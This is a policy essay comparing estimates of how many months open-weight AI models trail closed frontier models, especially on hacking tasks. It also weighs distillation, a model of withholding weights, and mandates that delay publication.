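AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed models to find which had performed about as well. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, the hardest of which usually require more than ten years' experience. On those tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On a simulated company network, it matched only Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

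AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls halfway may lack hacking skill or only the ability to follow a long plan. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched also came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. The result therefore could not show how soon open models would match those two. A later estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

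A lag in months implies a rough difference in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks a little over half as long, and a model seven months behind can complete tasks about a third as long. Progress has since been faster than that trend, so each month of lag probably now means a larger difference.

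Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimate that the best open models trailed leading closed models in general ability by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. They measured general ability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, they took the best open model and looked back to the most recent leading closed model that was not clearly better. Their test was generous to open models, which counted as having caught up if they scored higher in as few as 5 per cent of statistical re-runs. When they required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

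CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It estimated each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* describes a different method, which measures the time between a closed model first passing a given benchmark score and an open model doing so. The gap was eight to ten months on eight benchmarks with private questions, and four to six months on nine with public questions.

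Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate of 4.4 months, based on how long a task each model can complete. Mozilla promotes open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's. The most recent estimate, from 3 December 2026, is Raschka's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

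| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Best open model, general index | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, five-subject method narrowed to four | About 6 months overall, 4 for hacking |
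| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | 93 days |

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek's own results put it level with closed models about two months old. AISI's short hacking tasks put it five months behind, and CAISI's broader set, which included questions that no developer could have trained on, put it eight months behind. Developers of open models may train more heavily for public benchmarks, which would explain why their models do worse on private ones. Companies that run open models for testers also sometimes introduce faults, which would make the gap on private tests look larger than it is.

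The lag also depends on the subject. Kimi K3 had no lag in front-end coding but was far behind at building attacks. An average hides this difference, so a policy on misuse needs to use the lag in the dangerous skill. Old benchmarks also hide differences between models. In CAISI's tests, every model scored 90 per cent or more on the three mathematics exams, which leaves little room to tell them apart. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging several years of models on one fixed set of benchmarks.

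Some of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from when the lag was measured. The lag is shortest on the day a strong open model appears and grows until the next one. Edwards and Emberson averaged it over every day, whereas AISI measured it at release. Nearly all the estimates leave out closed models that companies have built but not launched, so they understate how far ahead those companies are.

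Trend lines are a poor way to predict when open models will catch up with the frontier. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. The title was partly a joke, since the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. Raschka's measurement of a 93-day lag is from 3 December 2026.

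Users who run a private copy of an open model are also further behind the frontier than those who rent the largest open model from a host. In Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

### How much distillation shortens the lag

Anthropic and some American officials think Chinese developers keep up partly by training on American models' answers. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that Anthropic found more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. This is good evidence of copying, but weaker evidence of how much it helped. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 80 billion,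 between 1 and 2 per cent of the text in the main training stage of Olmo 3. But a small amount of well-chosen text late in training can improve a model a great deal.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* acknowledges that distillation aimed at one skill can produce large gains, but calls the effect of the operations Anthropic described "very mixed". Much distillation is routine. Ai2 used it for Olmo 3 (CNAS, 2026), and some companies sell tools for it.

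Distilling Fable 5 can't account for most of what K3 can do, though Moonshot is accused of building K3 that way. Because of the Commerce Department's letter, the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot released K3. That might be enough time to collect answers for the last stage of training. Moonshot could have distilled older Claude models for longer.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains K3's weakness at hacking. This could happen because a closed service refuses many hacking requests, leaving a rival few answers to learn from. If so, filters on closed models would lengthen the lag most in the subjects where delay matters most.

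Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a company with less computing power to compete: inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, and training on the outputs of their models, which is called distillation. Only the first can put it ahead. Just Security cites figures that give the United States about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 per cent, so copying might explain part of how Chinese developers stay so close. Their own skill is another explanation, and the simplest one for GLM-5.3 according to Interconnects. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict it. A developer could test this by training the same model with and without a rival's outputs.

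### A model of withholding

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts from the premise that keeping a model closed delays only people who can't get an equivalent elsewhere. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, may steal weights, distil a closed service or use a foreign model. Defenders, the many people and organisations that maintain and protect software, often can't do any of these. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get.

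Commey compares four policies a developer could choose: keeping the model under its control, giving selected defenders early access and publishing later, publishing with safeguards, or publishing with hardly any. Each policy's score is its benefits minus its harms over time, with later years given less weight, minus a one-off penalty for publishing a model that can't be recalled. Harm comes from casual misuse and from the gap between attackers' and defenders' abilities, and it grows faster than the gap does.

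If the developer keeps control of the model, adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a random time. A group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year has a probability of e^(−λt) of still having none after t years. Publication's benefit to the group is that probability multiplied by how useful the model is to it. Commey assumes rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. After a year, 39 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would still have no substitute, so publication would help defenders more if the model were equally useful to both. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other source, so they would gain nearly the whole capability.

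Commey's main result is that withholding a model favours sophisticated adversaries over defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. Even then, publishing the model is not necessarily better than controlling it. Publishing can become the better choice once adversaries are fast enough, but no speed is enough if casual misuse is severe or the irreversible harm from publication is large. Publication can also help adversaries more than defenders if the model is more useful to adversaries. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so publishing it still helps them slightly more.

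With Commey's starting values, the best policy was early access for defenders for 1.72 years, followed by publication. Publishing at once with safeguards came a close second, and permanent control was well behind. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Publish at once with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for defenders, then publish | 31.3% |
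| Keep control | 18.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, control nearly tied for first place. Within the original ranges, control was best in 2.5 per cent of the cases with the lowest casual misuse and 38.2 per cent of those with the highest. Commey calls the inputs illustrative and lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the time each group needs to find a substitute and the harm that casual attackers would add.

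Commey assumes that the groups' waiting times are independent, which fits the present dispute badly because a published foreign model reaches everybody on the same day. Adversaries then lose their head start over defenders, and the main argument that withholding backfires no longer holds. That leaves the simpler question of how much time withholding gains before that day.

### Whether restriction moves risk elsewhere

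Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative can make people less safe. Users would turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips, and nobody could see what they did. Countries without their own computing power would depend even more on foreign companies. Research Gomes cites found that only 39 countries host major public cloud centres, and 30 of those have AI chips.

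The evidence for displacement is weak. Gomes points to a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. This shows that people evade export controls, but not that the controls increased risk. A survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had found staff using forbidden public AI tools is also weak evidence, because many such tools are closed services that keep logs.

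If Washington banned GLM-5.3, users could switch to an illicit copy, but withholding a model better than any open one leaves them only weaker alternatives, which is the purpose of withholding it. Gomes's displacement argument is therefore stronger against banning existing open models than for publishing new frontier ones. The point about poorer countries is similarly limited. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3, so a country without large data centres gains more from small open models than from a requirement to open frontier ones.

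Gomes proposes building tamper-proof modules into AI chips that could prove what the chips had run. Gomes accepts that older chips without the modules would keep working for years, so the proposal could not protect a model that a mandate soon forced developers to release openly.

### What a five-month lag allows

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that it is too late to restrict AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users. That conclusion is fair for abilities that open models already have, but less fair for those they are still several months from reaching.

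Suppose, as an invented example, that Northlake launches its closed model N-5 on 1 March 2027 and a Chinese developer releases an equally capable open model on 1 August. Northlake can then delay open access to that ability by at most five months, even if it keeps N-5 closed until 2030.

The delay may protect defenders for less than five months. Suppose they use N-5 through Northlake's service to find and fix the flaws it can exploit. If that takes three months, withholding protects them for those three months, and the remaining two add nothing. If it takes eight, withholding protects them for five, and attackers have an open model for the last three whatever Northlake does. Withholding therefore protects defenders for the shortest of three periods: how long Northlake waits, how long the rival takes, and how long defenders need.

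Now suppose no rival is close and the next equally capable open model is 24 months away. Defenders who need eight months get all eight, provided Northlake waits that long. The gain is much larger for harms that take longer to guard against. If protection against a biological threat took three years, withholding the model would give defenders 24 months instead of five, and they would need all 24.

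The five months might also be only an average. If the rival's model were equally likely to appear in any month, with an average wait of five, there would be a 45 per cent chance of it arriving within three months, too soon for a plan that relied on having five.

### A mandate with a delay

A mandate could let defenders use a closed model first and require its developer to publish the weights later. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a typical defender finishes in time, before both the publication date and a rival's release:

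P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

μ is the rate at which defenders finish their work, λ is the rate at which a rival's model becomes available, and τ is the delay in years. The table uses invented values. Fast defenders need 3 months on average and slow ones 12. A near rival's model becomes available after 5 months on average and a distant rival's after 24.

| Delay before publication | Fast defenders, near rival | Fast defenders, distant rival | Slow defenders, near rival | Slow defenders, distant rival |
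|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 26% | 28% | 7% | 8% |
| 3 months | 50% | 60% | 17% | 21% |
| 6 months | 60% | 80% | 24% | 35% |
| 12 months | 62% | 88% | 28% | 52% |

With a near rival, waiting beyond six months hardly helps fast defenders, because the rival's model has usually arrived by then. Helping slow defenders work faster does more. At a three-month delay, cutting their average from twelve months to three raises the chance from 17 to 50 per cent, higher than any delay in that column could raise it. Fixes also have to reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Commey suggests publishing once specific work is finished, such as testing patches and protecting systems, instead of on a fixed date.

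Competition, by contrast, favors publishing early. If Northlake published N-5 in April or May, companies could host it for several months before the Chinese model appeared. After August they would already have an equal open model, and N-5 would mainly help customers who want an American one, such as agencies that bar Chinese software. If open models kept improving at AISI's earlier rate for hacking tasks, by the following March the best one could handle tasks almost three times as long as N-5 could, and few customers would choose N-5. If the lag is five months and defenders need three, the useful period for publication is between the third month and the fifth, but if defenders need eight months, there is no useful period.

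Northlake's investors would want a longer delay. In the earlier example, N-5 cost $500 million to train and earned $80 million a month, falling to $10 million once other companies could host it. Northlake would recover its money in 29 months if it published the model after three months, and in 15 if it waited five. The Chinese model would reduce Northlake's sales anyway, though perhaps not by much. Closed providers took 96 per cent of spending on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure that Tom's Hardware cites, although open models were only about three months behind on Epoch's index. Many customers evidently pay for the best model available, so publishing early could cost Northlake far more than a rival's release would.

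If the nearest rival were far behind, publishing N-5 after eight months would give the public 16 months of open access it would not otherwise have had. Both competition and attackers whose targets were still unprotected would then benefit most from a mandate. For biological threats that take years to guard against, any delay long enough for defenders would be too long to help competition.

Congress could instead require publication only once an open model had matched the closed one. This would limit the added harm, but it would bring little competitive benefit beyond giving users an American alternative. Officials would also have to decide when a match had occurred. V4 Pro matched GPT-5.4 in DeepSeek's own tests, but only the much older GPT-5 in CAISI's. Under such a law, the choice of test would have decided whether OpenAI had to publish GPT-5.4.
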